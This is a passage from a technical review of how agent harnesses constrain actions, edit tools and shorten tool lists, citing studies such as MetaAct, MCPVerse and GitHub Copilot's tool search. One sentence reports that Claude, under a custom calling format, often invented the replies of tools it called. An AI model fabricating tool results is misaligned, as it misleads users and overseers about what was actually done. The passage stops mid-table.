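Language models also attempt impossible actions. In a chess competition between models, 78% of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses came from illegal moves, according to *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had the same model write a program to keep its moves legal and revise the program using feedback from the game. The programs prevented every illegal move in 145 text-based games, and the model outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro when using them. Both models date from 2025, and a newer model that rarely breaks the rules would gain less.

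A ban on failed actions can easily block valid ones too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a tool call right after seeing it fail. The harness keeps a list of failed calls and prevents the model from writing the final token of any of them. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which usually begins the same way. For example, the agent may need to call `create_event` again with a corrected date.

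### The same rule as advice and as a constraint

Unlike chess, many tasks have no written rules defining which actions are invalid, so the agent finds out only by failing. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns records of failed runs into constraints, and compares those constraints with written advice based on the same failures.

For example, some tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, require the agent to select a thermometer before it selects the substance to measure. The wrong order can end the run immediately. This rule can be written into the model's instructions as advice, or enforced as a constraint by a small program that blocks the agent from selecting the substance until it has selected the thermometer.

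To make a constraint, a language model compares failed and successful runs, then picks one of six rule templates and fills in the details. One template requires one kind of action to come before another, and a second forbids repeating an action that just had no effect. Ordinary software turns the completed template into a working constraint. The system can't express rules that don't fit one of the templates.

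Before using a constraint, the system replays it over stored logs and counts which of the recorded actions it would have blocked. The constraint has to pass three tests:

- It blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
- It blocks no more than 15% of the effective actions (those that changed what the agent observed) in successful runs and in the better failed runs.
- In successful runs alone, it blocks no more than 10%.

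If a constraint fails, the model is shown which useful actions the constraint blocked and which wasted ones it missed, and can try again, for up to three rounds in total. Replay requires no new runs, but it can't check written advice, because a log doesn't show how the model would have acted if its instructions had included that advice.

For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues kept the failure records, test tasks, model and number of allowed actions the same. In ScienceWorld, the agent broke the rule in 70% of runs, with or without advice. The constraint cut this to 0% and raised the average score by 10.2 points on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit, while advice barely changed the score. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the violation rate was 40% with neither, 39% with advice and 1% with the constraint. The constraint raised the score there by 8.0 points.

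Even well-timed advice had limited effect. When a constraint blocked an action, the agent received the exact rule and two more attempts, but it complied only 35% of the time in ScienceWorld, compared with 88% in WebShop. Explanations still helped in a ScienceWorld test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Returning a message after a violation raised the score by 5.7 points, and blocking the action as well raised it by 8.6.

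The full system also competed with 14 other methods on four benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Best of the other methods | MetaAct | Hand-written constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 134 | 95.5% | 95.5% | not tested |
| ScienceWorld | 60 | 26.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 60 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 61.7% |
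| WebShop | 100 | 29.0% | 27.0% | 26.0% |

MetaAct produced no constraints for ALFWorld, so constraints can't explain its score there. The best evidence for them comes from the controlled comparisons in ScienceWorld and WebShop. All the models tested were fairly small or cheap, and results varied among them. With Qwen3-8B, the smallest, the constraint scored 5.8 points higher than advice, but the confidence interval included zero.

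Constraints can also make runs longer. MetaAct used about 85,000 tokens per ScienceWorld run, compared with 28,000 for the best competing method. When an action is blocked, the agent may plan more and retry, and runs that would have ended with an early mistake now continue.

### When a constraint blocks a correct action

In an early WebShop experiment, the model saw only failed runs when it wrote its rule, and the rule would have wrongly blocked actions in 61.4% of successful runs. The final system also uses successful runs because failures alone don't show which actions a rule must leave available.

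Replay catches many bad constraints but not all. On runs the system hadn't used to build the constraints, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5% for those replay had accepted and 23.1% for those it had rejected. In another pool of candidates, the harmful rate after replay was 18.8%. When Zhao and colleagues left out the replay check in ScienceWorld, the constraints caught about twice as many failures, but they also blocked correct actions, and the average score fell from 50.8 to 48.4.

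Constraints that are harmless on their own can cause problems when combined. A task's own rules blocked 35% of the agent's attempted actions, while a large set of overlapping rules blocked 51%. In 37% of runs, the overlapping rules blocked more than half of the agent's attempted actions.

Two rival systems in the main comparison, AgentSpec and OntoGuard, also block actions, but they fix their rules in advance without replay. They completed 34% and 30% of the ALFWorld tasks, while an agent with no constraints or written reasoning completed 80%. AgentSpec completed no WebShop tasks. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often these systems blocked correct actions, but scores this far below the unconstrained agent's suggest that the rules were far too restrictive.

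### Repairing the tools

A builder can also use failure records to improve the tools. In *AT-AT*, a Netflix study, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent scored records of earlier runs and let it edit the tools. It could rewrite their descriptions, change their code or add new tools, but the agent that used them stayed the same.

Claude Opus 4.7 edited the tools, and GPT-4.1 used them in simulated customer-service calls, with 30 attempts at each task that the editor hadn't seen. In a second version, the editor could change only the tools' descriptions.

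| Type of call | Original tools | Descriptions edited | Descriptions and code edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Only the seven-point gain in telecom with full editing was statistically significant (p = 0.003). The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the full editor received extracts from the failed runs in its instructions, while the descriptions-only editor had to open the files itself. This difference may not matter much, because telecom success also rose, to 47.6% and 38.4%, when the editors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could change code but had to open the files themselves.

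Editing a tool's code can prevent an agent's mistake, as in one airline call. A customer claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The original lookup tool returned the booking date, and the agent knew the current time, but the agent still accepted the claim and cancelled the booking. The edited tool returned the hours since booking, about 321, and a note that the booking was more than 24 hours old. The agent then refused the refund.

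### A new lookup tool in telecom

For the telecom calls, the editor added a tool called `get_line_by_phone`. One customer had lost mobile data on a phone whose number belonged to line L1002. With the existing tool, the agent could look up the customer by phone number, but the result listed three lines without showing which one had that number. The agent opened the first, L1001, and didn't notice that its number was different. It turned on roaming for the wrong line, saw that this line had data left, and passed the customer to a human.

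The new tool takes a phone number and returns the matching line. With it, the agent went straight to line L1002, found that the customer had used 15.1 gigabytes of a 15.0-gigabyte limit, and added more data. In another call, the agent succeeded with both sets of tools, but with the new set it asked the customer one fewer question and made two fewer lookups.

The agent did better with a longer list of tools. The existing tools were already sufficient, since a careful agent could find the right line by checking all three, but the new tool made correct execution more likely by doing the whole search in one call. The editor kept the old, general customer lookup, so the improvement came from adding a task-specific tool.

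The evidence for this one tool is thin. The agent found the right line in all five attempts with the new tools, while with edited descriptions alone it stopped at the wrong line in seven of 30. Even if the new tools made no difference and it still avoided that mistake 23 times out of 30, it would get five in a row right about 26% of the time. The editor had also changed five other telecom tools, so the seven-point gain can't be attributed to the lookup alone.

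The gain also didn't carry over to a wider group of agents. When Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the process with five different models using the tools, average telecom success fell from 41.4% to 40.7%. In retail, most failures were reasoning mistakes the agent made after the tools had given it the right information. Better tools could have fixed an estimated 3.1% of retail calls, compared with 8.9% in telecom.

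Editing descriptions can still be worthwhile. On three of Netflix's own MCP servers, the editor changed only descriptions, and the agents made 24% to 33% fewer tool calls. On one server they completed eight of 11 tasks instead of six, and on the other two they completed as many as before.

### Restricting a policy after training

*Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which restriction lowered accuracy. Its system, SHIFT, builds a new harness for every question. A small language model starts with a single agent that has no tools and can add agents, instructions or tools, using a library of 40 moves. The restricted action space therefore belongs to the model that designs the harness.

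This model was trained with all actions available, then tested with some removed and no retraining. The test used 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages.

| Moves allowed | Accuracy | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.4% | |
| Adding tools only | 67.9% | −1.5 points (−3.1 to −0.1) |
| Adding instructions only | 60.3% | −9.1 points (−12.0 to −6.4) |

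The instructions-only condition restricts the model more than its name suggests. The first agent is a coder, and the library has only four instructions for it, all about writing code or spreadsheet formulas. The other instructions are for agents that the restricted model couldn't add. For a question about two film directors, for example, the model could do little except stop or give the coder an instruction about writing clean code.

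Some of the loss probably comes from these badly suited instructions, because the same answering model scored 67.9% on the full set of 7,405 questions when given a plain request and no tools. The small model had also learned to choose each move with all the others still available for later steps. Huang and Ontañón's agents had a similar problem when the mask used in training was removed. Sagar and colleagues would have to retrain their model with the shorter list to separate the effect of the missing moves from that of the sudden change.

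## How tool choice suffers as the list of tools grows

The harness sends the tool list with every request, so researchers can test one model on the same requests with lists of different lengths and count how often it picks the right tool.

### Accuracy when the model sees every tool

In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba Cloud tested the company's Qwen3.6-Plus model on ToolBench, a public collection of tools. The model saw the definitions of every tool in the pool and had to select the target tool. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640.

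The error rate almost tripled, from 7.6% to 21.8%, while the list grew about 43-fold. Under the earlier assumptions for a task of six calls, the agent would choose correctly every time in 62% of tasks with the shorter list and 23% with the longer one.

The average extra tool did very little harm. If each of the 625 added tools independently had the same chance of drawing the model away from the right one, that chance was about 0.03%. Most of the added tools probably did no harm, and a small number may have caused much of the damage.

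On Alibaba's own tools, the share of requests where the model called no tool also rose, from 8% to 19%, as the list grew. At 752 tools, the definitions no longer fit in Qwen3.6-Plus's context window.

Older models seem to have handled long tool lists worse. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) reports that large tool lists lowered performance by up to 85% for some models, and predicts that each new generation will do better. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time from lists of up to 20 options, but only about 20% of the time from a list of 200. Qwen3.6-Plus did far better with three times as many options, but the options in the two tests were very different, so the gap is weak evidence of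 how much models have improved.

### The length of the text

A longer list also gives the model more to read. The definitions of 120 Alibaba tools for managing virtual networks took up more than 166,000 tokens with two Qwen models, or about 1,400 tokens per tool. Even with models that split text into fewer tokens, they took up more than 56,000. Qwen3-MAX took over 100 seconds to choose a tool and write the call when it had 120 tools, and over 200 seconds when it had 180.

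Li and colleagues suggest that the amount of text also makes the model choose badly. They compare the problem to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to overlook information in the middle of a long text. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the text got longer as the number of options grew.

Xiaoxiao Li varied the number of options and the amount of text separately. The options were skills, each with a short description and instructions for one kind of job. The model picks a skill by its description, much as it picks a tool. In this test, Li also gave the model the full instructions, in versions of roughly 30, 100 and 300 tokens per skill. With 150 skills, the longest version added about 45,000 tokens and the shortest about 4,500.

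Adding skills lowered accuracy sharply in all three versions, while longer instructions made no clear difference. This is evidence against text length as the main cause, at least for lists of this size. But Li wrote the instructions from templates, and a model may easily skip such uniform text. The longest version was also much shorter than Alibaba's 166,000 tokens.

### Number or similarity

Li's main curve appears to show a limit on how many options a model can handle. Accuracy was stable for short lists and then fell quickly, reaching half its maximum at about 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini. She compares this to the limits of human working memory.

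A second experiment suggests instead that models confuse skills with similar descriptions. Li started with up to 20 clearly different skills, and both models chose correctly every time. She then gave each skill one or two competitors, which had similar descriptions but did something else. A skill that adds numbers, for example, might get a competitor that averages them. One competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30%, and two lowered it by 17 to 63%.

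Accuracy depends on whether the skills compete with each other, as well as on how many there are. A list of 20 different skills gave perfect accuracy, but a list of ten skills with one competitor each, also 20 in total, scored 18 to 30% lower. With ten skills and two competitors each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time. The weaker GPT-4o-mini did so 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing within each group of three.

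Similarity could explain most of the main curve. Li built her 200 skills from 40 categories of five and drew the shorter lists from them at random. With all 200 skills, a model that always found the right category but then guessed among its skills would be right 20% of the time, almost exactly what the two models scored. Shorter lists contain fewer skills from the same category, so guessing would work better. It would be right 45% of the time with 84 skills and 42% with 92, while the real models scored about 48% at those points. Li doesn't make this comparison, but it suggests that the sharp fall may be due more to categories having more similar skills in longer lists than to any fixed capacity.

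The wrong choices may also matter less than the scores imply. In another of Li's tests, one group contained "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", but only one counted as correct. An agent that picked either of the others would probably still have completed the job. Duplicates are a problem only when they behave differently, for instance if one searches current customers and another searches an old archive.

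These results don't show that the number of tools is harmless by itself. Li tested lists without competing skills only up to 20 skills, and all her skills were synthetic. A test with several hundred clearly different tools would give better evidence, although such a list might be hard to find because large catalogues tend to contain overlapping tools.

The Alibaba tests, which used real tools, offer some evidence that a short list of close matches can still be hard to choose from. Li and colleagues showed the model only the 15 closest matches from a catalogue of 3,616. When the right tool was among them, the model chose wrongly about one time in six. With 15 ToolBench tools, it was wrong about one time in 13, though the two sets of tools differ in other ways.

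### Science tools with no steady gain

A larger catalogue should at least help by covering more tasks. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, tested this with small tools for calculations in physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials science, such as converting pressure units or calculating the volume of a gas. The system divided each problem into steps and retrieved three tools per step from a library of 100, 250 or 500.

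The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | No tools | 100 tools | 250 tools | 500 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 59% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Having tools helped all three models, but none did better overall with 250 or 500 tools than with 100. The effect varied by subject. When the library grew from 100 tools to 500, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 26% to 29% in mathematics but fell from 43% to 33% in materials science.

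The model never had to read the whole library, so a longer prompt can't explain the lack of progress. Lu and colleagues blame similar tools, such as two versions of a heat calculation that make different assumptions about their inputs. As the library grows, these can push the right tool out of the top three or appear alongside it and confuse the model. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often either happened. The first 100 tools may also have covered most of what the problems needed, leaving little for the next 400 to add.

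### Tools that interfere with one another

An agent can also fail even when each tool on its list would work on its own. Microsoft Research calls this tool-space interference, a term that also covers longer runs, higher costs and poor recovery from errors.

Its main example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which a coordinating agent assigns work to other agents that browse the web, use a command line, write code and read files. Suppose a developer adds an agent with tools for GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. The coordinator can now do many GitHub tasks by opening the website in the browser, running a command or using the new tools.

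An agent that can use a browser, the command line and GitHub tools can run into problems when it switches between them. Programmers often keep several versions of a project, called branches. Selecting a branch in the browser doesn't switch the command line to it, so the agent's next command may change the wrong version. Permission to use the GitHub tools doesn't log the browser in either. The agent may then spend several steps looking for the cause of a problem it would have avoided by using only one of the three.

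Interference can lower both selection accuracy and correct execution in the earlier formula. A test that measures only whether the agent picks the right tool would miss the drop in correct execution. The GitHub case is only an illustration of this.

In the team's survey of MCP servers, most servers had four tools or fewer, though the largest had 256. Across the servers, 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". A user who connects several small servers can therefore create a confusing list of tools that none of the servers' developers tested. Some software refuses to load two tools with the same name. Claude Code adds a prefix to each name, which prevents the clash, but the model still has to work out which search tool to use.

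### The cost of the tool-calling format

Even one tool can make an agent worse. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared models that solved problems by written reasoning alone with models that could also call tools. They call the performance lost to the calling procedure itself the "tool-use tax".

Zhang and colleagues took their first set of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and gave the model only a calculator as a tool. To find where the losses arose, they added one part of the procedure at a time. They first made the model answer in the style of a tool-using agent but without a tool, then let it call a dummy calculator that did no calculation, and finally connected a real one. Most of the questions also contained added sentences that were related to the topic but did not help solve the problem.

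| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-calling style, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Dummy calculator | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Real calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

All three models scored 14 to 33 points lower with a real calculator than with no tool. The added sentences weren't the main reason, since GPT-4.1-mini's score also fell on the original questions, from 93.2% without the calculator to 75.4% with it.

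Zhang and colleagues treat the drop between the second and third rows as the overhead of calling tools. This probably overstates the overhead, because a dummy calculator can also cause errors if the model relies on it for a real result. The difference between the first and last rows is a safer measure of how much the whole arrangement reduces performance.

In at least half of its failures with the real calculator, each model made too few successful calculations to finish the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a small checking program that could make the agent take another step before answering. On a separate set of test questions, the program raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, so stopping too early caused part of the performance loss.

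These models had little to gain from the calculator. A model also solved, by written reasoning alone, 90 to 95% of the problems it solved with the real calculator but not with the dummy. On HotpotQA, where the agent had four tools for searching, reading, comparing and calculating, the overall loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

These experiments show that removing a tool can help even when the model has no other tool to confuse it with, provided the model can do the work itself. They don't measure the effect of a long list, since the models never had more than four tools. The result may not hold for the strongest current models, which are much more capable than the three tested.

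### When more tools help

All the tests of selection accuracy above count only one tool as correct, so an extra tool can only add a possible mistake. In real work, an extra tool may also offer another way to finish the task.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, allowed for this by scoring the final result and ignoring the route. They wrote 250 tasks, such as finding travel information or editing files, and collected 552 working tools from 65 MCP servers. They then tested 12 models in up to three modes:

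- Oracle mode offers only the servers that the task's author judged necessary.
- Standard mode offers every server that any of the tasks needs, which makes 32 servers with more than 220 tools. Their definitions take up about 44,000 tokens.
- Max-Scale mode offers all 65 servers and takes up about 140,000 tokens.

The table shows success rates for six of the models. A dash means that the definitions didn't fit in the model's context window.

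| Model | Oracle | Standard | Max-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6% | 52.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.4% | 49.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.8% | 32.2% | – |

Lei and colleagues report that Qwen3-235B-2507, GLM-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, all promoted as models for agents, did better in Standard mode, where they had to find their tools among more than 220, than in Oracle mode. Claude's gain was only 0.1 points, effectively no change, though it is striking that having to find its tools did not lower its score. GLM-4.5's gain of four points could easily be chance with 250 tasks. Only Qwen's gain of 8.4 points is large enough to take seriously, and most of it came from the hardest tasks, where its success rate rose from 27.1% to 43.9%.

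Claude's attempts at one task show how extra tools can help. The task's author had solved it with two tools from a server for viewing data. In Oracle mode, Claude called one of them with text where the tool required a true-or-false value. The tool returned an authorisation error, and Claude gave up. In Standard mode, Claude made the same mistake but then switched to a general tool, `fetch`, and completed the task.

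Oracle mode's tool list is therefore imperfect. It guarantees one route that worked for the author, and an agent that fails on that route may have no other. Standard mode adds alternatives, and the term G in the *Lomekwi* version of the success formula covers success through them.

Claude and Qwen lost 18 and 22 points in Max-Scale mode, which added nearly 100,000 tokens but few new benefits. Each extra server in Standard mode is necessary for at least one task, so it has a fair chance of helping with another. None of the 33 servers added in Max-Scale mode is necessary for any task, and Lei and colleagues included some purely as distractors. Claude had a context window of 200,000 tokens, so it may sometimes have run short of room. Qwen lost even more with a window of a million, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

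The largest drops in MCPVerse came instead from how the models had to call the tools. GPT-5 fell from 68.1% in Oracle mode to 23.4% in Standard mode, and Kimi-K2 from 59.4% to 16.3%. Their programming interfaces accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues had to describe the tools in the prompt and ask for calls in a custom format. With this method, Claude often invented the tools' replies and scored 15.1% in Standard mode, compared with 62.4% through its normal interface. In Oracle mode, GPT-5 did equally well with either method. Its drop in Standard mode is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle 220 tools through an interface that accepted them.

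All these models date from 2025, and newer evidence doesn't settle whether later models gain from a larger list. Qwen3.6-Plus still chose less accurately as its ToolBench list grew, but that test gave no credit for solving a task another way. Testing current models in MCPVerse's three modes would answer the question directly. A model that recovers well from errors should gain more from alternatives, but it may need them less often if it also makes fewer errors.

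### The 20-tool rule

OpenAI suggests using fewer than 20 functions and calls this a soft suggestion, but developers often repeat it as a fixed limit. Microsoft Research quotes the advice in full, including the instruction to test performance with different numbers of functions. In their talk on the same research, Easterbrook and Payne call it a "20-tool threshold".

None of the experiments here supports a fixed limit of 20 tools. Claude 4 Sonnet did as well with more than 220 tools as with a handful, while GPT-4o-mini struggled with ten skills and ten competitors. The calculator tests showed a large loss with a single tool.

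Tools also differ in how much text they contain, which a count of them doesn't show. MCPVerse's Standard mode uses about 200 tokens per tool, compared with about 1,400 for Alibaba's network tools on two of the Qwen models. Twenty of the Alibaba tools can therefore use as many tokens as 140 from MCPVerse.

Builders can test their own agent with several list lengths and score both its tool choices and its completed tasks. When a score falls, they can check whether the agent confused two similar tools, called none, or picked the right one and then failed. If it confused two tools, rewriting or merging them may fix the problem without shortening the rest of the list. For applications with many functions, OpenAI now suggests letting the model search for rarely used tools, as Claude Code does.

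## Shortlists: showing an agent only a few tools at a time

When an agent needs hundreds of tools, the harness can keep them all and show the model a shortlist of only a few for each request. The model can then call the right tool only if the harness has put it on the list. Coverage therefore depends on how well the harness predicts what a request needs, as well as on which tools exist.

### How a shortlist is made

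A program called a ranker scores every tool in the catalogue by how well its name and description match the request. The harness shows the model the top few, and the model chooses one and calls it as usual.

Rankers work in two main ways. A lexical ranker, such as the widely used BM25, scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. An embedding ranker uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose the description of `create_event` is "add an appointment to the calendar". A lexical ranker could easily miss it for the request "Book half an hour with Jane", because the two texts share no important words. An embedding ranker would probably find it, but embedding rankers often overlook exact identifiers, such as the name of a cloud product.

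Alibaba Cloud's system combines the two. Li and colleagues compared it with other rankers by giving Qwen3.6-Plus each ranker's top 15 tools from a catalogue of 3,616. The last column of the table is the second divided by the first.

| Ranker | Right tool on the shortlist | Model picked the right tool | Picked it when it was on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| Embeddings only | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
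| Trained on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

The combined ranker had the lowest selection accuracy but the best overall result. The extra requests it covered were probably vague or unusual, which makes them hard for both the ranker and the model. Selection accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to compare shortlists.

Shortlists also save time and tokens. In a test on tasks typical of Alibaba's customers, an agent that saw all 372 tools took 55.7 seconds and about 506,000 tokens on average. With 15 tools, it took 6.2 seconds and 21,000 tokens.

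### One tool, five tools or a varying number

The best length for a shortlist is harder to settle. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, pooled 370 functions from a public benchmark. Many were similar, including three area calculators with slightly different names. For each of 120 test requests, a lexical ranker ordered the functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one from the list it saw.

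Two of the lists had a fixed length, one tool or five. For a third, a small program went down the ranking and used the ranker's scores to decide after each tool whether to stop or add another. It could stop early when the first tool scored far higher than the rest. These adaptive lists averaged 2.2 tools.

| Tools shown | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Right tool chosen | Requests out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
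| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 78 |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 86 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 88 |

Claude chose more accurately from the shorter lists, but the five-tool list gave better overall results because it contained the right tool more often. The first row shows 100% because Claude had only one tool to choose from.

The ranker put the right tool first for 78 requests, and Claude chose wrongly on four of those when it saw five tools. For another 23 requests, the right tool ranked second to fifth, and Claude found it in 14. Compared with showing only the top tool, showing five therefore lost four requests and gained 14, while the adaptive list lost three and gained 11. For the remaining 19 requests, the right tool ranked sixth or lower, and the coverage figures imply that the adaptive list never included it.

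A lead of two requests is too small to show that the five-tool list is better than the adaptive list. The six-point gap in selection accuracy also exaggerates the benefit of a shorter list. The adaptive list left out the right tool in about nine of the 23 harder requests, and selection accuracy excludes those requests. If the five-tool list had been scored on the same mix of easy and hard requests, its accuracy would have been about 90%, which would remove around 40% of the gap.

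Repantis and colleagues repeated the test with an embedding ranker and found a wider gap, 96.1% against 84.6%. The same caution applies.

### Bits-over-random

The program that set the length of the adaptive lists wasn't trained to maximise right choices. Its reward came from a measure called bits-over-random, which Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, had introduced for document searches. The measure compares a shortlist's coverage with what a random list of the same length would achieve:

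bits-over-random = log₂(coverage / coverage of a random list)

If one tool out of N is right, a random list of K tools contains it with probability K/N. A random list of five tools from 370 would include the right one 1.4% of the time. The real five-tool list included it 84.2% of the time, which is 62 times as often, or about 6.0 bits, where each bit is a doubling over chance. A list of all 370 tools always includes the right one but scores zero bits, because it does no better than chance. Doubling a list's length without changing how often it includes the right tool lowers the score by one bit.

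The measure is good at identifying shortlists that succeed only because they are long. Suppose a catalogue has 60 tools and six of them could do the job. Thirty tools picked at random would include at least one of the six 99% of the time, so a ranker that achieves 99% coverage with 30 tools has done no better than chance. Repantis and colleagues' rule of thumb is that even a perfect ranker can hardly beat chance once a random list would contain three to five useful items on average.

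But bits-over-random ranks the three lists in the Meta test backwards. The single tool scores about 7.9 bits, the adaptive list 7.0 and the five-tool list 6.0, though the model made the most right choices with the five-tool list and the fewest with the single tool. Halving a list always adds one bit, whether it goes from 200 tools to 100 or from two to one, but the harm an extra tool does varies with how similar the tools are and how well the model can tell them apart.

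*The 99% Success Paradox* gives an example of the same blind spot. A library has 1,000 books, ten of them relevant to a reader's question. One librarian brings 20 books, six of them relevant, and another brings 12, four of them relevant. The second scores higher, 3.13 bits to 2.45, because 12 random books are less likely than 20 to include a relevant one. A reader who wanted as many relevant books as possible would still prefer the first. Repantis and colleagues accept that the measure favours selectivity over coverage. They present the adaptive program as a way of studying it and do not suggest deploying the program.

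### Hard requests and weak rankers

An adaptive list should help most when the ranker is unsure. Repantis and colleagues tested this on 600 ToolBench requests, with 50 candidate tools for each. They measured only coverage here, so no model had to choose from the lists.

| Position of the right tool | Requests | Adaptive list | Five tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 272 | 100% | 100% |
| 2nd to 5th | 116 | 74.4% | 100% |
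| 6th to 20th | 76 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 21st or lower | 136 | 0.2% | 0% |
| All | 600 | 61.9% | 64.7% |

The fixed list scored zero in the third row because of how the requests were grouped, since a list of five can't contain a tool ranked sixth. The study emphasises this row, where the adaptive list recovered about 13 of the 76 requests, but the adaptive list also lost about 30 in the row above. A fixed list of 20 would cover every request in the first three rows, 77.3% of the total, though the model might choose less accurately from it.

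With a weak ranker, the adaptive list becomes long. On another benchmark, MetaTool, the lexical ranker put the right tool first only 33% of the time. Tool names there often share no words with the request, such as `reflect_notes` for a question about time dilation. The program kept adding tools until its lists averaged 80.7 out of 100 candidates. These lists covered 96.2% of requests, but random lists of that length would cover about 81%. With an embedding ranker, which put the right tool first 60% of the time, the lists averaged 2.3 tools and covered 73.3% of requests.

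A better ranker can also make the program stop adding tools too soon. On the 370 functions, lists based on embeddings averaged 1.4 tools and covered 85.0% of requests, while a fixed list of five covered 97.5%. Adding three or four tools to cover another eighth of the requests would have been worthwhile, provided that the model could still tell the tools apart.

A ranker's score on one catalogue is also a poor guide to its score on another. The ranker trained on ToolBench was almost perfect there, but it found only 78.6% of the right tools at Alibaba. Some of Alibaba's customers type little more than an identification number, which leaves any ranker with almost nothing to match. Li and colleagues therefore had the system rewrite requests using knowledge of the company's products, which raised accuracy from 80.8% to 99.7%.

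### Copilot's cut from 40 tools to 13

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used to start with about 40 built-in tools in Visual Studio Code, and users who connected MCP servers could have hundreds. In November 2025 GitHub announced a core list of 13, chosen from data on usage and performance. These tools are for viewing a project's structure, reading and editing files, searching, and using the terminal.

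The remaining built-in tools went into four groups, for notebooks, web pages, the editor's workspace and testing. Each group appears on the list as a single "virtual tool", which the model can open to reach the tools inside. This shortened the list without making any tool unavailable, and breadth hardly changed because the terminal stayed on the list.

GitHub first asked a language model to sort MCP tools into groups. This was slow and expensive, sometimes produced too many groups, and occasionally left tools out. GitHub now groups the tools by their embeddings and uses a language model only to summarise each group.

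Grouping created a new problem, because the model had to guess which group to open. When a user asked it to fix a bug and merge the change into another branch, it often opened the groups for search, documentation and local version control before it found the merge tool among GitHub's own tools. The harness now compares the request with the embedding of every tool and puts the best matches on the list from the start. In GitHub's tests, the model already had the tool it needed in view 94.5% of the time. The figure was 87.5% when a language model picked the tools and 69.0% with the old fixed list. (GitHub gives the improvement over the fixed list as 27.5 points, although its two figures differ by 25.5.)

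With the shortlist, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2 to 5 percentage points more of the programming tasks on benchmarks including SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified. Average response time fell by 400 milliseconds. GitHub reported that with the full list, the agent had ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and made unnecessary calls.

In its announcement, GitHub didn't report how many tasks it ran, how often it repeated them, or how the results differed between the two models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so two points would be ten tasks in a single full run, and two runs of the same agent could differ by that much. A five-point difference would be harder to attribute to chance. GitHub also used performance data to pick the 13 tools. If that data came from the same benchmarks, the reported gain is probably somewhat higher than users would see, just as a toolset tuned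 on 20 test tasks does worse on new ones.

### Letting the model search for tools

A shortlist made at the start of a task can miss needs that only appear later. In 2026, tool search became a common alternative, in which the model starts with a few core tools and one for searching the catalogue. If an office assistant finds halfway through a job that it must file an expense claim, it can search for "submit expense", receive the definitions of the closest matches and call one of them. If the first search fails, it can try other words, which an ordinary shortlist doesn't allow.

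Anthropic's current Claude documentation page, *Tool search tool*, sets the default at five tools per search and recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools permanently loaded. The model also won't search for a tool unless it has some indication that a useful one exists. Anthropic suggests describing the available categories of tools in the agent's instructions, for example by mentioning that it can search for tools to use with Slack or Jira.

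Copilot also adopted tool search. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) reports its effects on real users, from a four-day experiment with OpenAI models and a seven-day experiment with Claude models. The table shows changes in the median.

| Models | Tokens per turn | Tokens per user | Time to first output | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −9.8% | −9.0% | −6.9% | −5.3% |
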